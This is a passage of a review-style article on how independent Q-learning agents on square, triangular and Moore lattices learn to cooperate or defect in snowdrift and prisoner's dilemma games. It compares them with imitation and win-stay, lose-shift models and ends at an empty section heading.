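# Cooperation among independent Q-learning agents on lattices: how the neighbourhood shapes stable patterns

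## The games, the lattices and the learning agents

Research on cooperation among Q-learning agents on lattices draws on evolutionary game theory, statistical physics and machine learning. The model puts one agent on each site of a lattice, which is a regular grid. Every agent repeatedly plays a simple two-person game with each of its nearest neighbours, and in each round it either cooperates or defects. It learns which to do from its own payoffs through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method.

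Researchers use the model to study when self-interested learners cooperate and how cooperators and defectors end up arranged in space. Most earlier lattice models assumed imitation, in which an agent copies the action of a neighbour that earned more. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that imitation fails to explain up to 38% of strategy changes in behavioural experiments, and that people often see what others do but not what they earn. A Q-learner does not need to know its neighbours' earnings.

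The final behaviour of such learners depends heavily on the game. In the snowdrift game, Ding, Zhang and colleagues found that the learners form regular alternating patterns whose shape follows the lattice (*Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, 2024). In the prisoner's dilemma, Ku, Ou and colleagues found modest cooperation and no obvious spatial pattern (*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, 2026).

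### Three games

If two neighbours both cooperate in a round, each receives the reward, R. If both defect, each receives the punishment, P. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector receives the temptation, T, and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff, S.

In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who cooperate steadily. The snowdrift game reverses the order of the last two payoffs, so T > R > S > P. *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes two people driving up an icy road who find a snowdrift across it. If either digs, both can drive on. Each would prefer that the other dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

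Numerical versions of the game usually fix R at 1 and P at 0 and let one number vary. The best reply to the other player's action is the action with the higher payoff against it in the table.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift (0 < b < 1) | 1 | 1 − b | 1 + b | 0 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Strong prisoner's dilemma (0 < b < 1) | 1 | −b | 1 + b | 0 | Defect | Defect |
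| Weak prisoner's dilemma (1 < T < 2) | 1 | 0 | T | 0 | Defect | Either: both pay 0 |

In the table, b is the dilemma strength, and a higher b favours defection. Ding and colleagues use the snowdrift matrix, and Ku and colleagues use the strong prisoner's dilemma. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) and *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) use the weak prisoner's dilemma. In these two papers, b instead stands for the temptation T, which runs from 1 to 2.

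In the strong prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields exactly b more than cooperating, whatever the neighbour does. In the weak one, an agent whose neighbours all defect gets zero either way, so it gains nothing by switching from cooperation to defection. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator and a defector together get (1 − b) + (1 + b) = 2, the same as two cooperators. A population of such mixed pairs therefore has the same average payoff as one in which everybody cooperates, though the defectors get the larger share. In the strong prisoner's dilemma, a mixed pair gets only 1 in total.

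On a lattice an agent plays one action against all its neighbours at once, so its best reply depends on how many of them cooperate. If n of its k neighbours cooperate in the snowdrift game, cooperating earns n + (k − n)(1 − b) in total and defecting earns n(1 + b), so cooperating earns more exactly when n/k < 1 − b. With four neighbours and b = 0.4, an agent does better to cooperate if at most two neighbours cooperate and to defect if three or four do. In the strong prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more for every n.

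### Three lattices

All the lattices here have periodic boundaries, with the right edge joined to the left and the top to the bottom, so all agents on a lattice have the same number of neighbours. On a square grid, an agent with a von Neumann neighbourhood plays with the 4 sites above, below, left and right of it. The Moore neighbourhood adds the 4 diagonal sites, for a total of 8. On the triangular lattice, each site has 6 nearest neighbours. Adding the two sites along one diagonal to the von Neumann neighbourhood gives the same lattice on a square grid.

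Lattices also differ in how far neighbourhoods overlap. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, count the neighbours that two adjacent sites share. Adjacent sites share no neighbours with the von Neumann neighbourhood and two on the triangular lattice. With the Moore neighbourhood, they share four if they are side by side and two if they touch at a corner.

Shared neighbours matter because they form triangles. On the von Neumann lattice, which has none, a checkerboard lets every agent play the opposite of all four neighbours, which is each agent's best reply in the snowdrift game. But when three agents are all neighbours of one another, at least two must play the same action, because there are only two actions. Physicists call this frustration, a term from the study of magnets, where the same problem arises when neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite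 directions. The Moore neighbourhood is more frustrated still. The four agents in any two-by-two block are all neighbours, and even if two play each action, two of the six pairs match. On lattices with such triangles, no regular pattern can let every agent play the opposite of all its neighbours, and more than one compromise is possible.

Overlap has another effect, which counts most for agents that imitate: it gives a compact group of cooperators more links among its own members.

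### How one agent learns

Each agent keeps a Q-table, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. The table has one row for each state, meaning what the agent observes before it acts, and one column for each action. In Ding and colleagues' model, the state combines the number of neighbours who cooperated in the last round with the agent's own last action. An agent with four neighbours therefore has ten states and twenty table entries, and an agent with eight neighbours has eighteen states and thirty-six entries. In other models the agent observes only its own last action, so its table has four entries.

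The rule for changing the table goes back to Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, and to Watkins's earlier doctoral thesis. After an agent in state s takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it replaces the old entry as follows:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. The bracketed term is the agent's new estimate, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted highest value it expects from the new state.

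The learning rate α sets the weight of the new estimate against the old one. With α = 0.1, the value in Ku and colleagues' main runs, an experience keeps about a third of its original weight after ten more updates of the same entry. With α = 0.75, as in Mangold and colleagues, it keeps a sixteenth after two. The discount factor γ sets the weight of future rewards. If an agent earns r in every round and stays in the same state, its entry approaches r/(1 − γ), which is about 1.1 times r for γ = 0.1 and 10 times r for γ = 0.9. The exploration rate ε is the probability that the agent ignores its table and acts at random. Without exploration, an agent might never discover that an action it has stopped using has become the better one.

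At the start, agents receive random actions and random table entries between 0 and 1. One round then runs like this for all of them together:

1. Each agent reads its state from the actions of the last round.
2. With probability ε it picks an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the larger entry in the row for its state.
3. When all agents have chosen, each plays its action against every neighbour. Its reward r is the average payoff per neighbour.
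4. The new actions put each agent in a new state, s′.
5. Each agent updates a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took. The rest of the table stays as it was.

In a snowdrift game with b = 0.4 on the von Neumann lattice, an agent that cooperates when one of its four neighbours also cooperates earns 1 from that neighbour and 0.6 from each of the others, so r = (1 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.7. If the old Q-table entry is 0.5, α and γ are both 0.1, and the best entry in the row for the new state is 0.6, the fresh estimate is 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.76 and the new entry is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.526. Defecting would have earned the agent 1.4/4 = 0.35, half the reward for cooperating. In a strong prisoner's dilemma with the same b and the same neighbours, defecting would still have earned 0.35, but cooperating would have earned −0.05.

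Mangold and colleagues instead draw one agent at random, let it act and update, and then draw another. On their lattice of 100 by 100 sites, 10,000 draws make one step. They also sum the payoffs from all neighbours, whereas Ding and colleagues average them. On a full lattice, summing gives rewards four times as large as averaging does. This does not change the choices of an agent that follows its table once the starting values have faded, because the agent only compares entries. Timing does matter, because when all agents move together, two neighbours can switch at the same moment, each responding to an action the other has just abandoned. When agents move one at a time, each responds to its neighbours' latest actions.

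### Many learners at once

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table of a single Q-learner converges, with probability 1, to the true long-run values under optimal play. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that rewards and state changes follow fixed laws that depend only on the current state and action. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

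The lattice models break the last condition because they deliberately hold α constant, so the Q-table entries would keep fluctuating even if each agent were alone in a noisy environment. The requirement of fixed laws also fails, because an agent's neighbours are learning too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that if all the other agents keep fixed policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and its solution is a best reply to the others. On the lattice, what an agent has learned about cooperating next to one cooperator may date from a time when its neighbours had quite different Q-tables. The values it is trying to estimate change while it estimates them, a problem called non-stationarity.

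The 1992 convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that an agent's state includes everything that determines its next reward. This would not hold here even if all the neighbours' Q-tables stayed fixed, because each neighbour's next action depends on its own surroundings, most of which the agent cannot see.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, gave the name independent learners to agents that apply Q-learning while ignoring one another. They warned that these agents' values need not converge, but added that the approach can work if every agent's strategy eventually settles. In their experiments the strategies did settle, though not always on the best outcome. However, those agents all received the same reward and explored less and less, whereas agents in a lattice dilemma have conflicting interests and usually explore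 at a constant rate. Mangold and colleagues write that exploration also ensures convergence with many agents, because it makes them visit every state often enough. This seems to claim too much, since frequent visits are only one of the conditions for convergence and don't stop the neighbours' strategies from changing.

Cooperation that looks stable can be temporary even with only two agents. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies a pair of learners in a prisoner's dilemma, using a smoother exploration rule under which an action becomes more likely as its Q-table entry rises. For some settings, cooperation lasted long enough to appear stable before the pair's behaviour slowly changed. Raising the discount factor could make the pair oscillate indefinitely. These agents had only one state and were not on a lattice, so the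 result does not carry over directly, but it is a good reason not to treat a flat cooperation curve as proof of stability.

Convergence is still possible. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) relates it to the exploration rate, the payoffs and the average number of neighbours in a random network. In some of its experiments, 200 agents converged when each had few neighbours.

### When a pattern counts as stable

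Agents in these models never stop exploring, so no pattern is ever completely fixed. In Ding and colleagues' runs, with 10,000 agents and ε = 0.01, about 100 agents choose at random in each round. About half of them pick the action their table favours anyway, so about 50 act against their tables. A stable pattern is one that keeps its form despite these random choices.

The most common measure is the cooperation level f_C, the fraction of agents cooperating, averaged over the last part of a run. Studies differ widely in how long they run before measuring it. Ku and colleagues ran 2 million rounds and averaged the last 10,000, over 50 separate runs. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* used 100,000 steps and averaged the last 5,000. For agents that don't move, Mangold and colleagues used 20,000 steps and averaged the last tenth. Their agents learn faster because they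 have small tables and a high learning rate, but the longer runs deserve more trust, given transients like those of Goll and colleagues.

A steady f_C also gives little information about spatial structure. A perfect checkerboard has f_C = 0.5, and so does a population in which every agent tosses a coin each round. Ding and colleagues therefore track the number and average size of anti-coordinated domains over time. These are regions with a repeating pattern in which agents tend to play the opposite of their neighbours. If the number rises and then falls while the average size keeps growing, small domains are merging and the pattern is taking over the lattice. If both grow and then level off, the domains persist, but disordered regions between them keep them from merging. If the number falls while the average size barely changes, the small early domains are dying out before they can spread.

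Near the values of b at which one regime gives way to another, Ding and colleagues found many small domains and a few very large ones. The frequencies of domain sizes follow a power law, in some cases cut off at the largest sizes, so the domains have no typical size. Such distributions often appear in physical systems that change continuously from one state to another, and Ding and colleagues suggest that the same happens here. They did not test this, because it would require simulating Q-learning populations on lattices of many different sizes, which takes a lot of computation.

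The remaining measures follow single agents through time. Ku and colleagues record how many rounds in a row an agent cooperates or defects, and how often it switches. If agents switch only about as often as exploration alone would make them, their Q-tables have settled on one action. If they switch far more often, f_C can stay flat while agents keep changing their actions, because as many start cooperating in each round as stop.

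## Cooperation on lattices when agents follow fixed rules

In the older lattice models, each agent holds an action and changes it according to a fixed rule. Three imitation rules are common. Under copy-the-best, or unconditional imitation, an agent adopts the action of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. Under the replicator rule, an agent compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour and, if the neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. The Fermi rule also uses one random neighbour, but the probability of copying rises smoothly with the payoff difference, so an agent sometimes copies a neighbour that earned less. A noise parameter, K, controls how often this happens.

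### How clusters protect cooperators

When everyone in a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma with everyone else, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so imitation eliminates cooperators. On a lattice, cooperators can survive by forming compact clusters in which they mostly meet one another, a mechanism called network reciprocity. Comparing payoffs at the edge of a cluster shows when this works.

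Take the weak prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earns T. On the Moore lattice, place a 3 × 3 block of cooperators among defectors. The cooperator in the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8, one in the middle of a side earns 5, and one at a corner earns 3. The best-placed defector stands opposite the middle of a side, touches three cooperators and earns 3T. Under copy-the-best there are three cases:

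- If T < 5/3, the side cooperator's 5 beats 3T, so the defector facing it turns cooperator and the block grows.
- If T is at least 5/3 but below 8/3, the defector no longer has a reason to switch. The block still holds, because every cooperator on its rim touches the centre, which earns 8.
- From 8/3 upwards the defector outearns even the centre, and the block decays.

On the von Neumann lattice, a 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows for any T below 2. Each cooperator touches two others and earns 2, while each defector beside the block touches only one cooperator and earns T. After one step the block has a notch at each corner, and a defector in a notch earns 2T, more than the cooperators next to it. Those cooperators remain cooperators because each also touches an inner cooperator that earns 4.

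Hauert's (2002) *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* gives the growth conditions for any sucker's payoff S as T < 2 + 2S for corners on the von Neumann lattice and T < S + 5/3 for edges on the Moore lattice. In the strong prisoner's dilemma, with T = 1 + b and S = −b, both conditions reduce to b < 1/3. In Hauert's simulations on a 51 by 51 grid, these thresholds roughly marked where cooperators persist under copy-the-best.

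The result depends heavily on the copying rule. Hauert found that updating agents together or one at a time made little difference, but that randomness in the copying shrank the cooperative region. Moyano and Sánchez (2008), in *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that on the von Neumann lattice copy-the-best sustains cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma, whereas a population using only the replicator rule ends in full defection at every T above 1. Cooperation survives more easily on the Moore lattice, where Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, found that cooperators using a replicator-type rule could invade a population of defectors if the cost of cooperating was below about 15% of the benefit. That corresponds to b ≈ 0.18 in the strong prisoner's dilemma, about half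 the limit from the block calculation. Close to the threshold, cooperators needed a cluster of about 60 to survive.

### The drop near T = 5/3

Martin Nowak and Robert May started this line of research in 1992 with memoryless agents on a square grid, all updating at once by copy-the-best. Cooperators and defectors persisted side by side, and the cooperation level fell in steps as T rose. The steps follow from the arithmetic above. Payoffs depend on whole numbers of games won, so the outcome changes only when T crosses a fraction, such as 3/2 or 5/3, that reverses a comparison between payoffs.

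In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) reran the model on a 100 by 100 Moore lattice, 1,000 times for each value of T, starting with half the agents cooperating. The cooperation level stayed high for most values of T up to 1.55. It was 0.43 at T = 1.60, 0.21 at 1.65 and about 0.0002 at 1.67, just past 5/3. A level of 0.0002 is about two cooperators per lattice on average, equivalent to one nine-agent block in every fourth run. Above 5/3, every lasting cluster was a solid rectangle with sides of at least three agents.

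These rectangles can still grow for T up to 5/3, so they cannot explain why cooperation falls before that point. Segovia-Martin's explanation is that the irregular clusters, which are far more common in a random starting pattern, stop growing from about T = 1.60. Few clusters that can still grow are left, and their domains do not merge within the 99 steps of a run.

Some of the turnover in Segovia-Martin's clusters is probably permanent and would persist in longer runs, as a comparison with *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* by Burovski, Malyutin and Shchur (2018) suggests. They follow Nowak and May in letting each agent also play against itself, which adds 1 to every cooperator's total and nothing to a defector's. A cooperator on a straight edge then earns 6, so straight edges of cooperators advance for T < 2 instead of T < 5/3. A defector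 at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5T, which beats the 9 of a fully protected cooperator once T > 9/5. Between 9/5 and 2, each action therefore invades the other, and the pattern never settles. Burovski and colleagues saw every agent on a 30 by 30 lattice keep switching, about once every four steps, while the cooperation level stayed around 0.31. Without self-play, the same calculation puts this regime between 8/5 and 5/3, the range where Segovia-Martin counted about 65 unstable clusters per lattice and almost no stable ones.

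The rectangles that survive above 5/3 are also fragile. Hauert found that the slight randomness of a rule similar to the replicator rule destroyed such static blocks. Exploration also adds randomness, so a cluster that survives without growing under copy-the-best is poor evidence of what Q-learners can sustain.

### Number of neighbours and shared neighbours

Segovia-Martin also ran the game on a random network in which every agent had eight neighbours, as on the Moore lattice, but neighbouring agents rarely shared a neighbour. Cooperation began to fall at T ≈ 1.1 and reached 0.19 at T = 1.45. Much of the cooperation on the Moore lattice therefore comes from the overlap between neighbourhoods, not just their size.

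Flores and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing seven lattices. They used the von Neumann, triangular and Moore neighbourhoods, the honeycomb (three neighbours per site), the kagome lattice (a pattern of triangles and hexagons with four neighbours per site), and cubic lattices in three and four dimensions. Their main test was a public goods game, in which each cooperator in a group of G agents contributes 1 to a pot, the pot is multiplied by a factor r, and all members share it equally. In the "focal" version, an agent's payoff comes only from the group centred on itself. Agents used the Fermi rule.

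Larger groups needed a higher r to sustain cooperation, since more members share each contribution. Dividing r by G corrects for this. At the same r/G, cooperation on the two-dimensional lattices increased with the number of neighbours. It was highest with the Moore neighbourhood, followed by the triangular lattice, then the two lattices with four neighbours, and lowest on the honeycomb. The same order appeared in a strong prisoner's dilemma with self-play, after a similar rescaling. The claim that more neighbours help cooperation holds only after rescaling, which matters when comparing studies.

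Agents have four neighbours on both the kagome and von Neumann lattices, so comparing the two isolates the effect of overlap between neighbourhoods. Adjacent agents share one neighbour on the kagome lattice and none on the von Neumann lattice. The kagome lattice supported more cooperation in the focal game. With very little noise and r/G between 1/2 and 1, defectors wiped out the cooperators on the von Neumann lattice. Both actions survived on the kagome lattice, where clusters of cooperators kept growing in some places while defectors cut into them in others.

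Overlap does not always help. In the classic version of the game, where an agent collects from every group it belongs to, the von Neumann lattice did better than the kagome when half the agents cooperated at the start. When only 10% did, the kagome did better and cooperation died out on the von Neumann lattice. Small clusters of cooperators are enough on the kagome lattice, but the von Neumann lattice needs larger ones, which a sparse random start rarely contains. The cubic lattices did not fit the ordering by number of neighbours.

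The lattice also affects how much agents keep switching strategies. Burovski and colleagues found none of the square lattice's chaos on the triangular lattice. Most patterns there were static, with a few agents switching at the boundaries between clusters. But for 7/4 < T < 2, 348 of 900 agents switched, on average once in 590 steps. The runs lasted only 10,000 steps, so the pattern may have been slowly approaching a static state.

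### Why large neighbourhoods destroy cooperation

Widening the neighbourhood beyond the Moore lattice's eight sites soon weakens network reciprocity, and the payoffs at the edge of a cluster show part of the reason. Suppose each agent plays with everyone up to d sites away in every direction, diagonals included, so that d = 1 is the Moore neighbourhood. At a long straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator on the edge has (d + 1)(2d + 1) − 1 cooperating neighbours, and the defector facing it has d(2d + 1). The cooperator outearns the defector only if

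T < 1 + 2/(2d + 1).

The limit on T falls from 5/3 at d = 1 to 7/5 at d = 2 and about 1.18 at d = 5, and it approaches 1 as d grows. In wider neighbourhoods, agents on opposite sides of a border have nearly the same neighbours, so the defector's higher payoff per cooperator determines which of them earns more. This hurts cooperators most under rules that compare an agent with one random neighbour. Under copy-the-best, a defector at the border also sees the better-earning cooperators up to d rows inside, so cooperators keep advancing along a long straight border as long as T < 2 − 1/(d(2d + 1)), a limit that rises with d. Under that rule, cooperators probably have more trouble forming a cluster at all. The smallest block containing a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate grows from 9 agents at d = 1 to 25 at d = 2 and 121 at d = 5, so a random start becomes very unlikely to produce one.

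Szabó and Szolnoki (2008), in *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players*, simulated 4, 8 and 24 neighbours under the Fermi rule, in a weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.05. Cooperation was highest with 8 neighbours and died out with 24. At that temptation a cooperator on a straight border would still outearn the defector facing it, so comparing payoffs at the border understates how quickly noisy copying reduces cooperation. Cooperators could survive with 24 neighbours if a minority of agents were ten times as effective as the rest at passing on their action, because neighbours soon copy a cooperator in that minority, and it then gains from their cooperation.

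Cooperation collapses later when cooperating lowers an agent's payoff only slightly. In *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli (2004) let agents choose how much to invest in their neighbours instead of either cooperating or defecting. Agents copied the investment of their most successful neighbour, with occasional small mutations. With the Moore neighbourhood, the average investment settled at about 1.05, which lowers the investor's payoff by 0.7 per neighbour and raises that neighbour's by 5.2.

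| Distance d | Neighbours | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 24 | close to 1.05 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.04 |

Ifti and colleagues attribute the decline to agents near the border of a cluster, which meet more and more outsiders who invest little and earn a lot. Lattice size did not change the critical distance. Cooperation collapsed even in small neighbourhoods when the distance over which agents played and the distance over which they compared themselves with others differed by more than about half a site. Q-learners make no such comparison, so this explanation does not directly apply to them, and their response to neighbourhood size needs separate tests.

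### The snowdrift game under imitation

In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors coexist when everyone meets everyone, with a share 1 − b cooperating. Hauert and Doebeli reported in *Nature* in 2004 that a lattice often lowers this share, although it raises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. At high b, cooperators die out on the lattice. According to EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, the result holds on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, and whether agents update together or in turn.

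In the snowdrift game, the best reply is to do the opposite of one's opponent, so compact clusters do not benefit cooperators, who end up in thin, branching filaments that touch as many defectors as possible. Fu and colleagues compared this game with the prisoner's dilemma on the Moore lattice. As conditions worsened for cooperators, those in the prisoner's dilemma gathered into compact islands and met mostly one another, while those in the snowdrift game broke up into small branching clusters and met mostly defectors. Near the limit of cooperators' survival, the snowdrift clusters were often single agents or pairs.

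A lone cooperator among eight defectors earns 8(1 − b), and each of its neighbours earns 1 + b. The cooperator survives if it earns at least as much as they do, which means b ≤ 7/9, or about 0.78. In the simulations, cooperators failed to invade above this value, whatever the size of their initial cluster. If everyone met everyone, 22% of the population would still cooperate at b = 7/9.

Imitation suits this game poorly, because an agent that copies a successful neighbour becomes the same as that neighbour, when it would earn more by being different. An agent whose neighbours all defect would do better to cooperate, but it has no cooperating neighbour to copy. Q-learners can choose an action that none of their neighbours is using, and they form the regular alternating patterns that Ding and colleagues found.

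Even among imitators, space does not always reduce cooperation. Hauert found more cooperation on the Moore lattice than in a mixed population for T between 1 and 2, when agents copied the best and many began as cooperators. In that range, which covers the standard snowdrift game, the outcome depended closely on the starting conditions and the copying rule.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Under win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, an agent repeats its action after a good result and changes it after a bad one, without using any information about its neighbours' earnings. Fort and Viola (2004), in *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, gave this rule to every agent on a 100 by 100 lattice. Payoffs were R = 1, P = −1, T = τ and S = −τ, with τ above 1. An agent kept its action if its total payoff was positive, switched if it was negative and tossed a coin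 if it was zero.

With four neighbours, τ matters in only two situations. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting earns 3 − τ, and a defector with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting earns τ − 3. Both payoffs change sign at τ = 3, so the cooperation level has a single step there. With eight neighbours, it has steps at 5/3, 3 and 7. The last column shows an estimate that ignores spatial structure.

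| Neighbourhood | Range of τ | Cooperation level | Estimate without space |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | below 3 | 0.485 | 0.430 |
| von Neumann | 3 and above | 0.280 | 0.342 |
| Moore | below 5/3 | 0.563 | 0.461 |
| Moore | 5/3 to 3 | 0.436 | 0.420 |
| Moore | 3 to 7 | 0.366 | 0.386 |
| Moore | 7 and above | 0.320 | 0.334 |

At low temptation the larger neighbourhood gives more cooperation, though over a narrower range of τ. With twelve neighbours the cooperation level reached about 0.8, but only for τ below 7/5. The lattice structure raises cooperation by only 0.1 at most over the estimate, and at high temptation it lowers cooperation. Unlike the solid blocks that imitators form, the clusters consist mostly of boundary agents. For τ below 3 on the von Neumann lattice, 82% of the agents in cooperating clusters were on the boundary.

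These levels depend on synchronous updating. When agents updated one after another, cooperation fell to about 0.34 at low temptation on both lattices. The levels also depend on the rule's fixed payoff threshold between winning and losing, which Q-learners don't have. In the weak prisoner's dilemma no payoff is negative, so with a threshold of zero no agent would ever have a clear reason to switch.

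Fort and Viola defend their choice of rule partly with an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in which many human players used strategies of the win-stay, lose-shift type. Zheng and colleagues also note that imitation leaves some strategy changes unexplained. Together, these findings are fair evidence that people often respond to their own results and not only to other people's success. They are weaker support for Q-learning in particular, because win-stay, lose-shift responds only to the last round's payoff and keeps no record of earlier ones.

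## What each agent observes, and whether clusters can form

Agents that play win-stay, lose-shift react only to their last payoff, whereas a Q-learner's reaction also depends on its state. Two agents with the same Q-table and the same state favour the same action, even if their surroundings differ. How the state is defined therefore limits which rules of behaviour the agents can learn.

Most lattice models use one of three designs, with these numbers of states:

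| What the state holds | von Neumann (4 neighbours) | Triangular (6) | Moore (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own last action | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of cooperating neighbours | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 14 | 18 |

A Q-table favours one of two actions in each state, so a table with s states can express 2^s different rules. An agent that observes only its own last action has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, repeat the last action, or switch every round. None of them depends on what the neighbours did. To follow a rule such as "cooperate if at least two neighbours cooperated", the agent must observe how many neighbours cooperated. An agent that observes only this count has 32 possible rules on the von Neumann lattice and 512 on the Moore lattice. An agent that observes both the count and its own last action has 1,024 and 262,144, respectively.

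Larger tables take longer to fill, because an agent updates only one entry per round and some states hardly ever occur. Zheng and colleagues point out in their review that detailed states can also hold redundant information and can demand more memory and learning capacity than real individuals have. Ku and colleagues count cooperators among as many as 12 neighbours, with a table that grows to match. The count doesn't record where the cooperators are, so an agent on the von Neumann lattice with two cooperating neighbours cannot tell whether they are on opposite sides of it, as in a line, or on adjacent sides, as at the corner of a block. Recording which neighbours cooperated would take 16 states there and 256 on the Moore lattice.

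A self-regarding agent learns about its neighbours only through its payoffs, and these change its decisions slowly. With Mangold and colleagues' settings, α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8, an agent that has long cooperated among four cooperators earns 4 per turn, and its Q-table entry for cooperating again is close to 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. If all four neighbours start to defect, the agent's state is still "I cooperated last time", so it cooperates again and earns nothing. Each such turn shrinks the entry by 15%. If the entry for defecting in the same row is 10, the agent needs five of these turns before it changes its action. An agent that counted cooperating neighbours would move to another row as soon as it saw them defect, and could react at once if it had met that situation before.

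### Why a cluster does not protect a learner

Clusters protect cooperators among imitators because an imitator compares payoffs at different sites, but a Q-learner compares two actions at its own site. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.4, an agent in the middle of a cluster on the von Neumann lattice earns 4 by cooperating and 5.6 by defecting. A Q-learner eventually discovers this difference through exploration. Being surrounded by cooperators therefore increases its incentive to defect, whereas an imitator in the same place has only cooperators to copy.

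Cooperation can then benefit an agent only by changing what its neighbours do later. An agent cannot influence self-regarding neighbours with fixed tables, since each one's next action depends on its own last action. Against them, defecting is better in every round of the strong prisoner's dilemma and never worse in the weak one. Neighbours that count cooperators can respond to a defection because it changes their state, so they can give an agent a reason to cooperate.

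Clusters can still form among learners in some models. Zheng and colleagues describe one that uses a neural network instead of a table, in which cooperative clusters grew as γ rose until everyone cooperated. They also report a study in which spatial reciprocity appeared only when agents both played and learned within overlapping local neighbourhoods. But plain self-regarding learners have no obvious way to build clusters or hold them together.

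### Self-regarding learners on a lattice with gaps

Mangold and colleagues tested such learners in the weak prisoner's dilemma on their 100 by 100 von Neumann lattice. All tables started at zero, the exploration rate was 0.02, and they averaged the results over 10 runs. They also left some sites empty and varied the density ρ, the fraction of occupied sites.

There was little cooperation on the full lattice, as in earlier work with the same design. But it did not vanish at any tested value of the temptation T, whereas cooperators under the Fermi rule soon die out as T rises. Mangold and colleagues attribute the difference to players learning that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. That is hard to accept, because a Q-table with four entries holds no estimate of what the other agents do.

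A simpler reason is that both actions earn zero among defectors in the weak dilemma. The entry for the action an agent is using shrinks by 15% a turn while the other entry stays the same, so the agent soon switches and may later switch back. At any moment, some agents among the defectors are trying cooperation. In the strong prisoner's dilemma, an agent that tries this loses b per defecting neighbour, so the mechanism should be weaker there.

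Cooperation rose steadily as the lattice became emptier, and at low density it hardly depended on T. Part of the rise is unrelated to the dilemma, because an agent without neighbours never earns anything, so its table stays at zero and it cooperates at random half the time. On a lattice with randomly placed gaps, an agent has no neighbours with probability (1 − ρ)⁴. At ρ = 0.1 this is 66%, which alone would give a cooperation level of about 0.33. At ρ = 0.5 it is only 6%, and the extra cooperation there probably comes from agents with one or two neighbours, which more often face only defectors and so have nothing to gain from defecting.

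### Moving, copying and persisting

Mangold and colleagues then kept the two states but changed the actions, first adding a third action, "move", at T = 1.4. An agent that chose it tried to hop to a random empty neighbouring site and succeeded with probability p_d. It played at its new site if the hop succeeded and skipped the game if it failed. Cooperation varied only within a narrow range. It was lowest on an almost full lattice, and at lower densities it was lowest when moves hardly ever succeeded. In both cases, agents that try to leave mostly stay put, and a cooperator stuck beside a defector is easy to exploit.

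The results changed much more when Mangold and colleagues removed "cooperate" and "defect" as actions, leaving agents able only to move or copy the action of their highest-earning neighbour. For these runs they raised the exploration rate to 0.15 and averaged 20 runs of 100,000 steps. Cooperation disappeared at almost all densities and mobilities, except for a peak at low mobility near the percolation threshold, the density of about 0.593 above which occupied sites on this lattice form one connected cluster that spans it. The peak moved closer to the threshold as mobility decreased.

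At that density, the slow agents formed cooperative clusters that kept defectors out. Most agents inside the clusters chose to copy, and most defectors chose to move. When moves always succeeded, defectors quickly reached the clusters and outearned everyone in them. The cluster members then copied the defectors and began defecting. An earlier model with a fixed copy-the-best rule and no learning had produced a similar curve.

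A third action, "persist", strengthened cooperation. An agent that persists changes neither its strategy nor its position. The peaks became higher, and cooperation appeared at low mobility just below the threshold, where it had been absent. Inside the clusters, persisting agents surrounded the copying ones. A persisting cooperator does not copy a neighbouring defector, even one that earns more, so it shields the copiers behind it. It also benefits, because it earns more inside a cluster than it would alone or among defectors. Mangold and colleagues call this a symbiosis between the two kinds of agent.

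These clusters are weak evidence about ordinary Q-learners, because the agents used Q-learning only to choose when to imitate, move or stand still. Cooperation in the clusters spread by imitation, which reintroduces the comparison between sites that supports clusters in imitation models.

### Why some cooperation survives without memory

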